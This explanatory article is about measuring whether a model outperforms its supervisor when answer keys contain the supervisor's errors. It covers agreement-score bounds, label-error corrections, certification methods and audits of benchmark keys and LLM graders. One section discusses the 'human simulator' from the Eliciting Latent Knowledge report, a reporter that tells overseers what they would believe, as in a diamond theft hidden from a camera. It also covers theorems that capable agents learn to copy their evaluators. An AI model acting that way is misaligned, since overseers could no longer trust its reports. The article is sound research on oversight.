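# Measuring whether a model outperforms its supervisor when the test labels contain the supervisor's errors

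## How a correct model can be marked wrong

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from questions paired with answers. The supervisor is the person or model that provides the answers, and each answer, right or wrong, is a supervisor label. Developers then test the trained model on new questions and count how often its answers match an answer key, which the same supervisor often writes. Using the supervisor's key does little harm while the supervisor knows the subject better than the model does. Once the model is better than the supervisor, it loses a point each time it answers correctly where the key is wrong.

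Researchers have long known that models can outperform the people they learned from. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) traces the finding to psychology. Paul Meehl compared experts' informal predictions with simple linear formulas in 1954, and in 1970 Lewis Goldberg found that a formula fitted to experts' own predictions could beat those experts on new cases. Showing that a model outperforms its supervisor requires gold labels, which are answers we can trust as true because they come from a source more reliable than the supervisor. In Go, the final score is such a source, and AlphaGo showed its strength by beating champions. There is no such score for sorting images or judging the tone of a review, so testers usually take human labels as the truth. As Xu and colleagues point out, this assumes from the start that the human is better than the model.

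### Why supervisors err most on hard questions

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labels the way survey researchers treat answers to a questionnaire, as noisy measurements of a hidden true value. Some of the noise is random, such as a slip of the mouse, which can affect any question. The rest is systematic, meaning it depends on some property of the question, and the most obvious candidate is difficulty.

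People make more errors on hard problems partly by definition, since they tend to call a problem hard when people get it wrong. The chess site Lichess, for example, rates its puzzles by treating each attempt as a game between the puzzle and the player, so a puzzle's rating rises when players fail to solve it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study of small models supervising large ones, used these ratings to separate easy puzzles from hard ones. The paper describes good labels on easy examples and poor labels on hard ones as a natural kind of systematic error. It also warns that a puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model, and vice versa. A model can outperform people on the puzzles that are hard for them but easy for it.

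In other fields, the supervisor may not notice which questions are hard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of an engineer who labels code as correct or faulty. The labels can be right on all ordinary code and wrong on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to detect, and nothing on a label shows which kind it is.

Replacing the engineer with a model doesn't remove the difficulty. Many developers now have one language model grade another's answers, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that these judges make systematic errors, since their verdicts can depend on the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers. It also reports that most evaluation pipelines either treat the verdicts as ground truth or correct them with rules of thumb. A judge tuned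 on human evaluations also inherits the evaluators' biases, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the supervisor, who writes the answer key, is wrong on 300 of them, so the supervisor error rate (e) is 30%. One model taking the test has learned to copy the supervisor and repeats 285 of the 300 errors. Another has learned the true rule for the task and applies it well but not perfectly.

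| | Supervisor | Copying model | True-rule model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 700 questions with a correct key | 700 | 665 | 630 |
| Right answers on the 300 questions with a wrong key | 0 | 15 | 270 |
| True accuracy | 70% | 68% | 90% |
| Agreement score | 100% | 95% | 66% |

True accuracy (a) is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A supervisor-labelled test measures only the agreement score (A), the share on which the model gives the supervisor's answer. Xu and colleagues also distinguish accuracy against an unobserved "oracle" from agreement with human labels, and complain that many benchmarks confuse the two.

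The true-rule model gets 220 more questions right than the copying model and scores 29 points lower. Two quantities account for this. A correction is a question that the model gets right and the supervisor gets wrong; the true-rule model makes 270 of them, so its share of corrections (q) is 27%. A shared error is a question on which model and supervisor give the same wrong answer, and the copying model has 285, a share (r) of 28.5%. Each correction costs the model a point it deserved, and each shared error earns it a point it did not deserve. For the true-rule model, 90 less 27 plus 3 gives 66. (With more than two possible answers, a model and its supervisor can also be wrong in different ways. Such a question is neither a correction nor a shared error.)

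The supervisor scores 100% against labels it produced itself, so no model can appear to outperform it, even one that is more accurate.

In this example, removing the hard questions and keeping only those on which the supervisor is reliable would still rank the models in the wrong order. On the 700 questions with a correct key, the copying model scores 95% and the true-rule model 90%. The true-rule model's advantage lies entirely in the 300 questions that would be removed.

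The figures are invented, and an error rate of 30% is high. If the supervisor were wrong on 3 questions instead of 300, the faulty key could shift a model's score by at most 0.3 percentage points, too little to matter. The problem matters for tests at or beyond the limit of the supervisor's ability.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Training on supervisor labels can teach a model either to answer truthfully or to predict what the supervisor would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the second behavior its usual name, the human simulator.

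Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a vault with a diamond inside. The AI predicts what the camera will show after a given series of actions, and its developers train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The training uses simple scenes, where a person watching the video can be sure of the answer. The reporter might become what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which reports what the AI itself represents as happening. Or it might become a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Both give the same answers on the simple scenes. But if a robber has swapped the diamond for a fake and the video still looks fine, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

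When the supervisor's label is correct, a model gives the same answer whether it has learned to answer truthfully or to copy the supervisor. Only questions the supervisor gets wrong can reveal which rule the model has learned, no matter how many others are in the test.

If these questions appear in the training data, they reward the model for reproducing the supervisor's errors. Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. If 30% of the training labels are wrong, a model that always answers correctly will miss 30% of them, while a perfect simulator of the supervisor will miss none. Christiano made this point earlier in a blog post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, which contrasts an "intended policy" of answering honestly with an "instrumental policy" of doing whatever lowers the loss. When the label errors are predictable,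 the instrumental policy gets a lower loss.

Friedl and colleagues turned the argument into two theorems. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be human. Both theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which behave optimally, as judged by the training feedback, however their circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor some robustly capable agents over others may still produce an evaluation simulator. The second theorem doesn't quantify how likely this is.

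It is less clear how far the theorems apply to real models, which learn from finite data and fall well short of optimal. A learner that already tends towards the truth could also tolerate some bad labels. Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable, though that is far lower than 30%. They regard bad data as the more tractable part of the problem, and suggest, for instance, penalizing only answers that a human is confident are wrong, or having an AI critic point out where the human may be mistaken.

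A model also has to be able to predict an error to copy it, and Burns and colleagues confirmed that purely random errors do a student little harm. They doubt that human errors will be as harmless. Their large models may have learned little about the mistakes small models make, whereas future models will probably have learned in detail what mistakes people make, and may imitate them more easily.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

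Statisticians distinguish two ways in which test data can differ from training data. In covariate shift, the questions change, for instance by getting harder, while the labelling rule stays the same. In concept shift, the labelling rule changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example of each. Posts on two social platforms may differ in their subjects, but a given post expresses the same sentiment on both, so moving between platforms is covariate shift. Whether an article counts as local or world news depends on where the newspaper is, so moving to a paper in another country is concept shift. Burns and colleagues describe training on easy questions and testing on hard ones, with gold labels throughout, as covariate shift. They place their main experiments, in which the student learns from a weak model's labels and is tested against gold labels, closer to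 concept shift with noisy labels. They leave open which setup better models the real problem.

When a student is trained and tested on the supervisor's labels, both sets of labels follow the same faulty rule, so the test can look sound.

The distinction becomes unclear on very hard questions. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the standard measure of concept shift can take arbitrary values when test inputs lie outside the range of the training inputs, because the training data do not determine the labelling rule there. "Give the true answer" and "give the supervisor's answer" are both consistent with the same easy labels. Chen and Xia repair the definition by comparing labels at neighbouring training and test points, but their measure requires labelled test data, so it can't replace missing gold labels.

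### Substitutes for missing gold labels

Researchers mostly study this problem on tasks that have gold labels, which they hide from the model during training. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) score their methods this way in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and concede that any real task beyond human ability would lack such labels. Burns and colleagues introduced the weak-to-strong experiment, in which a stronger model (the student) trains on labels from a weaker model (the supervisor), and the experimenters keep gold labels for scoring. They report the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the student's gain over its supervisor divided by the gain that training on gold labels would have given. If the supervisor scores 70% and the student scores 90%, but would have scored 95% with gold labels, the PGR is 20/25, or 0.8.

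Other experimenters avoid bad labels in training by using only easy problems, which can be labelled reliably, and then testing whether the model does well on hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. Some studies use non-experts as supervisors and experts to supply the gold labels. In some fields, the answer can be established without relying on anyone's opinion, for example by a proof that a computer can check, the result of an experiment, or the recorded outcome of a forecast.

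Where none of this is available, testers can try to do without trusted labels, for example by looking for answers that are consistent with one another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) argues that only the case with no trusted labels matches real oversight, because nobody can label the target questions once a model is in use. A less strict option is to collect a few trusted labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that unlabelled data cannot show how useful a weak supervisor is to a student, and that a limited number of trusted "anchor" labels can supply the missing information. Its argument covers a simplified class of learners, and its experiments are all synthetic. Testers can also use trusted labels for adjudication, in which a more reliable source decides who is right on selected test questions. In the worked example, the true-rule model and the supervisor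 disagree on 340 questions, and a specialist who reviewed them would side with the model on 270.

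## What can be proved about a score based on the supervisor's labels

The sum in the worked example, 90 less 27 plus 3, works for any test. A model earns a point whenever it gives the supervisor's answer, either because both are right or because both give the same wrong answer. The model is right on a share a of the questions, and on a share q the model is right while the supervisor is wrong, so both are right on a − q. Adding the shared errors gives the agreement score:

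A = a − q + r

When a question has only two possible answers, a model facing a wrong key must either correct the error or repeat it. Then q and r add up to the supervisor error rate e, and replacing r with e − q gives:

A = a + e − 2q

For the true-rule model this comes to 0.90 + 0.30 − 0.54 = 0.66, and for the copying model it comes to 0.68 + 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.95, as in the table. A tester who has only the supervisor's labels can measure A, but even a tester who also knows e has one equation with two unknowns, a and q.

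### How far the score can be from the truth

The score differs from true accuracy by r − q. Since q and r together cannot exceed e, true accuracy must lie between A − e and A + e. It equals A + e if the model corrects all of the supervisor's errors, and A − e if the model repeats them all. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower bounds for this case, where the model's errors may depend on the labeller's.

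*Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that the best spam filters misclassified about 0.5% of carefully labelled messages, while people asked to sort messages got 3% to 7% wrong. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% can have a measured error rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%. A filter with a true error rate of 1% can have a measured rate anywhere from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter can appear better.

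Errors in the key can raise one model's score above its true accuracy by up to e and lower another's below its true accuracy by up to e on the same test. A lead in agreement score therefore guarantees a lead in true accuracy only if it is larger than 2e. With an error rate of 30%, the lead would have to exceed 60 points, and the copying model led by 29.

A very high score limits how far a model can outperform its supervisor, because the model can correct the supervisor only where the two disagree. Its true accuracy can exceed the supervisor's by at most 1 − A. The copying model disagrees with the supervisor on 5% of questions, so its true accuracy is at most 75%. The true-rule model's score is consistent with any true accuracy from 36% to 96%. This range contains the copying model's entire range of 65% to 75%, so the two scores and e are not enough to determine which model is better.

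### When a model outperforms its supervisor

Questions that the model and the supervisor both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect which is more accurate. The model is more accurate exactly when it is right more often than the supervisor on the questions where they disagree. The true-rule model disagrees with the supervisor on 340 questions. It is right on 270 of them and the supervisor is right on 70, a difference of 200 out of 1,000 questions, so its true accuracy is 20 points higher. The copying model disagrees with the supervisor on 50 questions and is right on only 15, so its true accuracy is 2 points lower than the supervisor's.

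A test that uses the supervisor's labels counts every disagreement between the model and the supervisor as the model's error, so a tester needs another source, such as adjudication, to find out which was right.

### If the errors are independent

The simplest assumption about q is that the model's errors have nothing to do with the supervisor's, so that the model is just as likely to be right where the supervisor is wrong as anywhere else. On a two-choice test, both are then right on a share a(1 − e) of questions and both wrong on (1 − a)e. Adding these gives:

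A = e + a(1 − 2e)

If e is below one half, a more accurate model has a higher expected score, so the test ranks models correctly given enough questions. But the gaps between scores are smaller than the gaps in true accuracy. With e = 0.2, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 74% and 68%, so a 10-point gap becomes a 6-point one. At e = 0.5 every model scores 50%, and above 0.5 less accurate models score higher.

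If the model's errors are independent of the supervisor's, a tester who knows e can also calculate the model's true accuracy as a = (A − e)/(1 − 2e). The true-rule model fits this assumption because it is right on 90% of the questions with a correct key and 90% of those with a wrong one, and the formula converts its score of 66% back to 90%. For the copying model, the formula gives an impossible 162.5%. Even a perfect model would score only 70% against a key with 30% errors, so a score well above 70% shows that a model shares some of the supervisor's errors, although a score below 70% does not show that its errors are independent.

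Dividing by 1 − 2e also magnifies chance variation, so the tester needs more questions. Lam and Stork calculated how many imperfectly labelled questions are worth one perfectly labelled question, and found that the number can be "surprisingly low" at realistic error rates. For a model with 90% true accuracy and a known e, the formula above implies about six such questions at e = 0.2 and fewer than two at e = 0.05.

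A supervisor may not be equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) present a more general correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It dates from 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a supervisor accepts a share s of right answers and rejects a share t of wrong ones, then A = sa + (1 − t)(1 − a), and solving for a gives a = (A + t − 1)/(s + t − 1). When s and t both equal 1 − e, this reduces to the formula above.

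All of this requires knowing the supervisor's error rates, which the labels alone may not reveal. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that how often annotators give each answer depends on both their errors and how common each true answer is. For example, a supervisor who answers "yes" to 40% of questions might be making no mistakes if 40% of the true answers are "yes", or might be wrong 20% of the time if a third of them are. Testers usually estimate the error rates from questions with gold labels.

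### If the errors are shared

On a two-choice test, each extra right answer raises a model's score by one point if the key is correct and lowers it by one point if the key is wrong. So the more accurate of two models scores lower exactly when its lead in right answers is larger on the questions with a wrong key than on the rest. The true-rule model answers 255 more of the wrong-key questions correctly than the copying model does, and 35 fewer of the others, so it scores lower despite being more accurate.

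Shared errors also undermine the Rogan–Gladen correction, because the same key then has different error rates for different models. In the worked example, the key accepts 70% of the true-rule model's right answers and rejects 70% of its wrong ones. It accepts 98% of the copying model's right answers but rejects only 11% of its wrong ones. Youden's J, s + t − 1, is 1 for a perfect key and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to the truth. It is 0.40 for the true-rule model and 0.09 for the copying model.

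Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences of about this size in practice. He had language models judge the answers that two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to MMLU-Pro benchmark questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model, which means collecting gold labels for each. Measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another saves labelling, but in his case study it produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In his simulations, when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, reusing the error rates gave a worse comparison than the uncorrected scores.

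Medical researchers have dealt with shared errors for decades, because they often have to evaluate a new test against an older, imperfect one. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, reanalysed the study behind the US emergency authorization of BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test. The study used PCR as its reference, although PCR itself misses some infections, and the rapid test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. Obradović calculates that if PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, the rapid test actually missed between 20% and 23.9%. The figure rises because the rapid test would also have missed most of the infections that PCR missed, and the study counted people with those infections as healthy.

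People's labelling errors overlap too, as figures from Cormack and Kołcz show. They had 80,476 emails with careful labels from the organizers of a spam-filtering competition, and two further labels for each email from web users. The first user's label differed from the organizers' on 5,535 emails, or about 7%. If users' errors were independent, the second user should have repeated about 7% of these. The second user repeated 1,467 of them, or 27%. Some of these may be the organizers' own mistakes, but one would expect this overlap if certain emails mislead most people. The second user agreed with the organizers on the other 4,068 emails, so the overlap was not large enough to hide which labels were better.

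Moderate shared error can leave a ranking intact, but it makes corrections that assume independence less trustworthy. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, cites a 2018 comparison by Holodnak and colleagues in which these corrections estimated accuracy less reliably the more the labellers depended on one another. Su also shows that several mediocre labellers can together be as informative as one expert. But his experiments use labellers with independent errors, and labellers who all make the same mistakes are no more informative together than one of them alone.

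### Performance gap recovered on supervisor labels

Weak-to-strong experiments compute the performance gap recovered (PGR) with gold labels. If a tester used supervisor labels instead, the supervisor would score 100%, and both of the gains that PGR compares would turn into losses. Dividing one loss by the other gives a positive number:

PGR on supervisor labels = (1 − student's score) / (1 − ceiling's score)

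Suppose the ceiling, which is the model trained on gold labels, performs like the true-rule model, with a true accuracy of 90% and a score of 66%. A student that answers by flipping a coin scores about 50%, so its PGR is 0.50/0.34, or about 1.47. It appears to have recovered about 147% of the gap.

| Student | True accuracy | Agreement score | PGR on gold labels | PGR on supervisor labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
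| Copying model | 68% | 95% | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Same as the ceiling | 90% | 66% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always right | 100% | 70% | 1.50 | 0.88 |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | −1.00 | 1.47 |
| Always wrong | 0% | 30% | −3.50 | 2.06 |

On supervisor labels, PGR is only the student's rate of disagreement with the supervisor divided by the ceiling's. It does not distinguish corrections from new mistakes, so a model that disagrees with the supervisor on every item gets the highest PGR. Readers need the raw scores to see that every student scored below its supervisor.

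### Certifying a model from annotators' agreement

Xu and colleagues proposed a way to show, without gold labels or known error rates, that a model outperforms people. The method requires several annotators to label the same questions, and it compares an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy with a lower limit on the model's.

The upper limit comes from how often the annotators agree with one another. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so annotators who often disagree cannot both be very accurate. Xu and colleagues assume that annotators are positively correlated, meaning that each is at least as likely to be right when another is right. Two annotators with accuracy p are then both right on at least p² of the questions, and agree at least that often. If they agree on 81% of questions, neither can be right on more than 90%. For K annotators, the upper bound U on their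 average accuracy is the square root of their average agreement:

U = √[(1/K²) × the sum of P(i and j agree) over all i and j]

The sum includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%. With only one annotator, U is therefore 100%, so if a single supervisor wrote the test labels, this method can never show that a model outperforms the supervisor.

With few annotators, the self-comparisons still make U too high. Xu and colleagues therefore also use an approximate version that leaves them out, and prove that the two versions converge as the number of annotators grows. With few annotators, the approximate version is not a true upper bound. If one annotator is always right and another flips a coin, they agree half the time, which gives a limit of 71%, below their average accuracy of 75%.

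The lower limit on the model's true accuracy is its agreement score against the annotators' combined answer, usually their majority vote. This requires a second assumption, that where the vote is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as any particular wrong one. The model then makes at least as many corrections as shared errors. Since A = a − q + r, the score A cannot be higher than the true accuracy a. If the score is higher than U, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator. Xu and colleagues attach a confidence score that allows for the limited number of test questions, but not for the chance that an assumption is false.

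They checked both assumptions on two artificial tasks with known answers. One task was to name the most common color in an image, and the other was to name the most common shape. Ten crowd workers labelled 100 images for each task. The workers averaged 84% accuracy on color and 54% on shape, and were slightly more likely to be right when another worker was. The second assumption also held. On shape images where the workers' combined answer was wrong, the stronger of two models was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. With enough annotators, the method correctly certified the stronger model on both tasks.

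Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published results on two collections of human-labelled text. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains film-review sentences that annotators rated from negative to positive, and has a two-category and a five-category version. Annotators for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

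| Test | Annotators per question | Strict upper bound | Approximate upper bound | Best model's score | Confidence, using the approximate bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five categories | 3 | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | Not certified |
| SST, two categories | 3 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% | 0.62 |
| SNLI | 5 | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 0.9999 |

The SNLI result is almost certain only under the approximate bound. Under the strict bound, the same calculation gives a confidence of about 0.7. The test also compares the model with the average individual annotator. A majority vote is usually more accurate than the individual voters, so a model could pass the test and still be less accurate than the majority-vote key.

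The main weakness is the second assumption. Xu and colleagues call it mild, because even random guessing satisfies it. On a two-choice test, any model that has independent errors and is right at least half the time also satisfies it. The copying model does not, because on the 300 questions with a wrong key, it gives the true answer 5% of the time and the supervisor's wrong answer 95% of the time. Its score of 95% is therefore not a lower limit on its true accuracy, which is 68%.

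This can lead the method to certify a model that is worse than the annotators. Suppose a large group of annotators shares a misconception that gives the wrong answer on 30% of yes-or-no questions. Each annotator also departs from the group's usual answer on a random 10% of questions. Any two annotators then agree on 82% of questions, so U is 90.6%, but their average accuracy is 66%. The majority vote reproduces the misconception. A model that repeats all of the vote's errors and makes errors on another 8% of the questions scores 92% and passes the test, although its true accuracy is 62%.

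The experiments with colors and shapes do not rule this out, because those models learned from computer-generated images, not from the crowd workers' labels, and so could not have learned the workers' mistakes. The sentiment and inference models did train on human labels, but nobody could check the assumption for them. Obradović discusses the opposite assumption, a "tendency to wrongly agree": when the reference test is wrong, the new test is more likely than not to make the same error. He considers this plausible when the two tests share physical features, such as the type of sample. On a two-choice test, this assumption makes the score an upper limit on true accuracy, whereas Xu and colleagues' assumption makes it a lower limit. A model trained on the supervisor's labels can obviously learn the supervisor's errors from them, so choosing between these assumptions requires evidence. Xu and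 colleagues recommend collecting some gold labels to check, and warn that annotators who collude could break the assumptions.

### Models of human labelling error

Whether annotators make the same errors depends on why they make them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* models the effects of difficulty, momentary slips, and annotators' lasting habits and gaps in knowledge. It also allows for two annotators interpreting a question differently without either being wrong. Difficulty is most likely to produce the shared errors that distort a ranking, because it affects many annotators at once. Adding annotators helps average out individual habits and slips, but does much less to correct errors on a question that misleads nearly everyone.

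The paper fits this model to 500 language-inference questions, each labelled by four people who reviewed the labels again two months later. When the consensus answer counts as the truth, the odds of an error are about nine times as high on ambiguous questions as on the rest. That figure needs some caution because the measure of ambiguity itself comes from the pattern of labels. The analysis also misses the errors that matter most here, because a mistake that all four annotators make becomes the consensus and counts as correct.

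When errors are defined by each annotator's own later judgment, differences between questions almost disappear, and lasting differences between annotators account for most of the variation. The paper concludes that this data fits several consistent interpretations better than a single truth with noise. It covers only one dataset and four annotators, so other tasks may well look different. Where that conclusion holds, a model that disagrees with the answer key may be following another reasonable interpretation, and neither the model's true accuracy nor the supervisor's error rate has a single value to estimate.

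## What audits of benchmark answer keys and automatic graders have found

In an audit, people recheck a benchmark's answers, usually with more time or better tools than its creators had. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. There were too many labels to check by hand, so they used a model to select examples for people to check. Their method, confident learning, estimates how often labellers confuse one category with another, then flags the examples for which a model's predictions most strongly favour a different label. Five crowd workers reviewed each example sent for checking, and the original label counted as an error if fewer than three of them accepted it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags.

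The share of wrong labels ranged from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% in QuickDraw (doodles), and averaged at least 3.3%. In ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs that researchers commonly use as a test, Northcutt and colleagues found 2,916 errors, or about 6%. The workers agreed on a single better label for 1,428 of them. For the rest, they saw both suggested objects in the picture, saw neither, or could not agree.

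### Larger models and systematic label errors

Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 ImageNet models. Removing the errors left the overall ranking largely unchanged, but the ranking changed sharply on the mislabelled photographs for which the workers had agreed on a new label. On these, NASNet-large, a large model, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. The larger models had learned more of the systematic errors in the labels, so they reproduced more of the errors in the answer key.

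To see how common label errors must be before they change which model scores higher, Northcutt and colleagues raised the share of errors in the test by removing correctly labelled photographs at random. In the actual test, about 2.9% of the photographs had a wrong label and an agreed replacement. When that share reached 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Larger models still tended to score higher on the original labels, so a tester who had only those labels could have picked the worse model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a rise of about 5 percentage points was enough for a small model to overtake a larger one of the same design.

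The way they chose the photographs probably exaggerates the reversal. A ResNet-50 flagged the suspect ImageNet labels, and a photograph entered the comparison only if workers chose the flagging method's label over the original. That favors models whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. The selection doesn't explain why larger models matched the wrong labels more often, and Northcutt and colleagues leave that open. The models may have learned errors from ImageNet's training labels, or developers may have kept the designs that scored best on a flawed test.

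### Graders weaker than the models they grade

When a test asks for a free-form answer, a grader, often a language model, has to decide whether the answer matches the key. A grader that can't follow the mathematics will make mistakes even when the key is right. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, studied this on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. Omni-MATH comes with its own grader, Omni-Judge, trained to compare a model's answer with the reference answer.

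A mathematician read all the problems twice, edited 647 of them and set aside 247 that included an image, asked for a proof or an estimate, or were otherwise defective. Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2. Ballon and colleagues graded every answer twice, once with Omni-Judge and once with GPT-5 mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place.

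The graders differed more as the problems got harder. Omni-Judge scored Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini about 3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of the problems, and 7 to 12 points lower on the hardest quarter. GPT-5 and Kimi received similar overall scores from both graders, but Omni-Judge scored them 2 to 4 points higher on the hardest quarter. As with the judge in Fiedler's study, no single error rate could correct the scores of all five models.

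Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. In 14 cases they found a fault in the dataset. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. Sometimes the only difference was an unsimplified fraction. In a harder case, the reference answer was a sum of n terms, which GPT-5 had reduced to n(n+1)/3, rounded up. The mathematicians used a panel of language models to help them prove that the two expressions were equal.

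Of the 14 dataset faults, 11 were wrong or incomplete reference answers. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 answered that the solutions are all the pairs for which m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). These include pairs missing from the key, such as (9, 2), for which m² + n² is 85 and mn − 1 is 17. The mathematicians confirmed that GPT-5's answer is the complete one. GPT-5 mini, the better of the two graders, marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge marked it right, but for the wrong reasons.

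The figure of 11 in 100 applies only to answers on which the graders disagreed, and is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. Ballon and colleagues did not systematically recheck the reference answers, partly because they had no trustworthy source to check against for some hard problems. They also did not review the answers on which the two graders agreed, except among the problems they had set aside, where agreement was little evidence that a grade was correct. Contests give partial credit for good estimates. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 points out of 20, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong. The two graders agreed on 88% of the estimation problems, and both rejected many strong estimates. On another 28 problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that it needed a missing picture or table. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

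### Graders that make the same mistakes as the model

Some graders work without a key and rely on their own knowledge. Such a grader is likely to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

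CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is what two models with these accuracies would reach if their errors were independent. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ and questions with k options, it is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1). CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models would, and its maximum is 1. Unlike error consistency, an older measure, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes into account how confident each model is.

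In the worked example, the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the true-rule model on 90%, so they are expected to agree on 66%. They do agree on 66%, which gives a CAPA of 0. The copying model is expected to agree with the supervisor on 57.2% of questions but agrees on 95%, which gives a CAPA of 0.88.

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judge models, measured by CAPA. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and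 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate on multiple choice (41% versus 51%).

Part of the correlation arises because accurate models tend to agree with accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found correlations of between 0.35 and 0.65, and the weakest was for one of the larger judges, Llama-3.3-70B. A tester therefore can't avoid the problem just by choosing a judge from another developer. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which would make such judges less independent over time. Their judges were all open-weight models from 2024. The trend is in how similar models are to one another, so it doesn't show that their mistakes are also becoming more like those of human experts.

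### Wrong answers in keys written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI assembled to test models at the limit of human knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe its answers as unambiguous and easy to verify. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed odd answers while testing its agents on the exam and asked chemists and biologists to investigate. They found that published research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions, as quoted in the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. The exam's makers then ran their own check and estimated 18% or 25%, depending on how they counted disagreements among experts.

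FutureHouse blamed the incentives behind the exam's design. The exam's makers accepted a question only if leading models failed to give its writer's answer. If the writer was wrong, models that answered correctly failed too, so the question looked hard. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, so they were unlikely to notice such errors.

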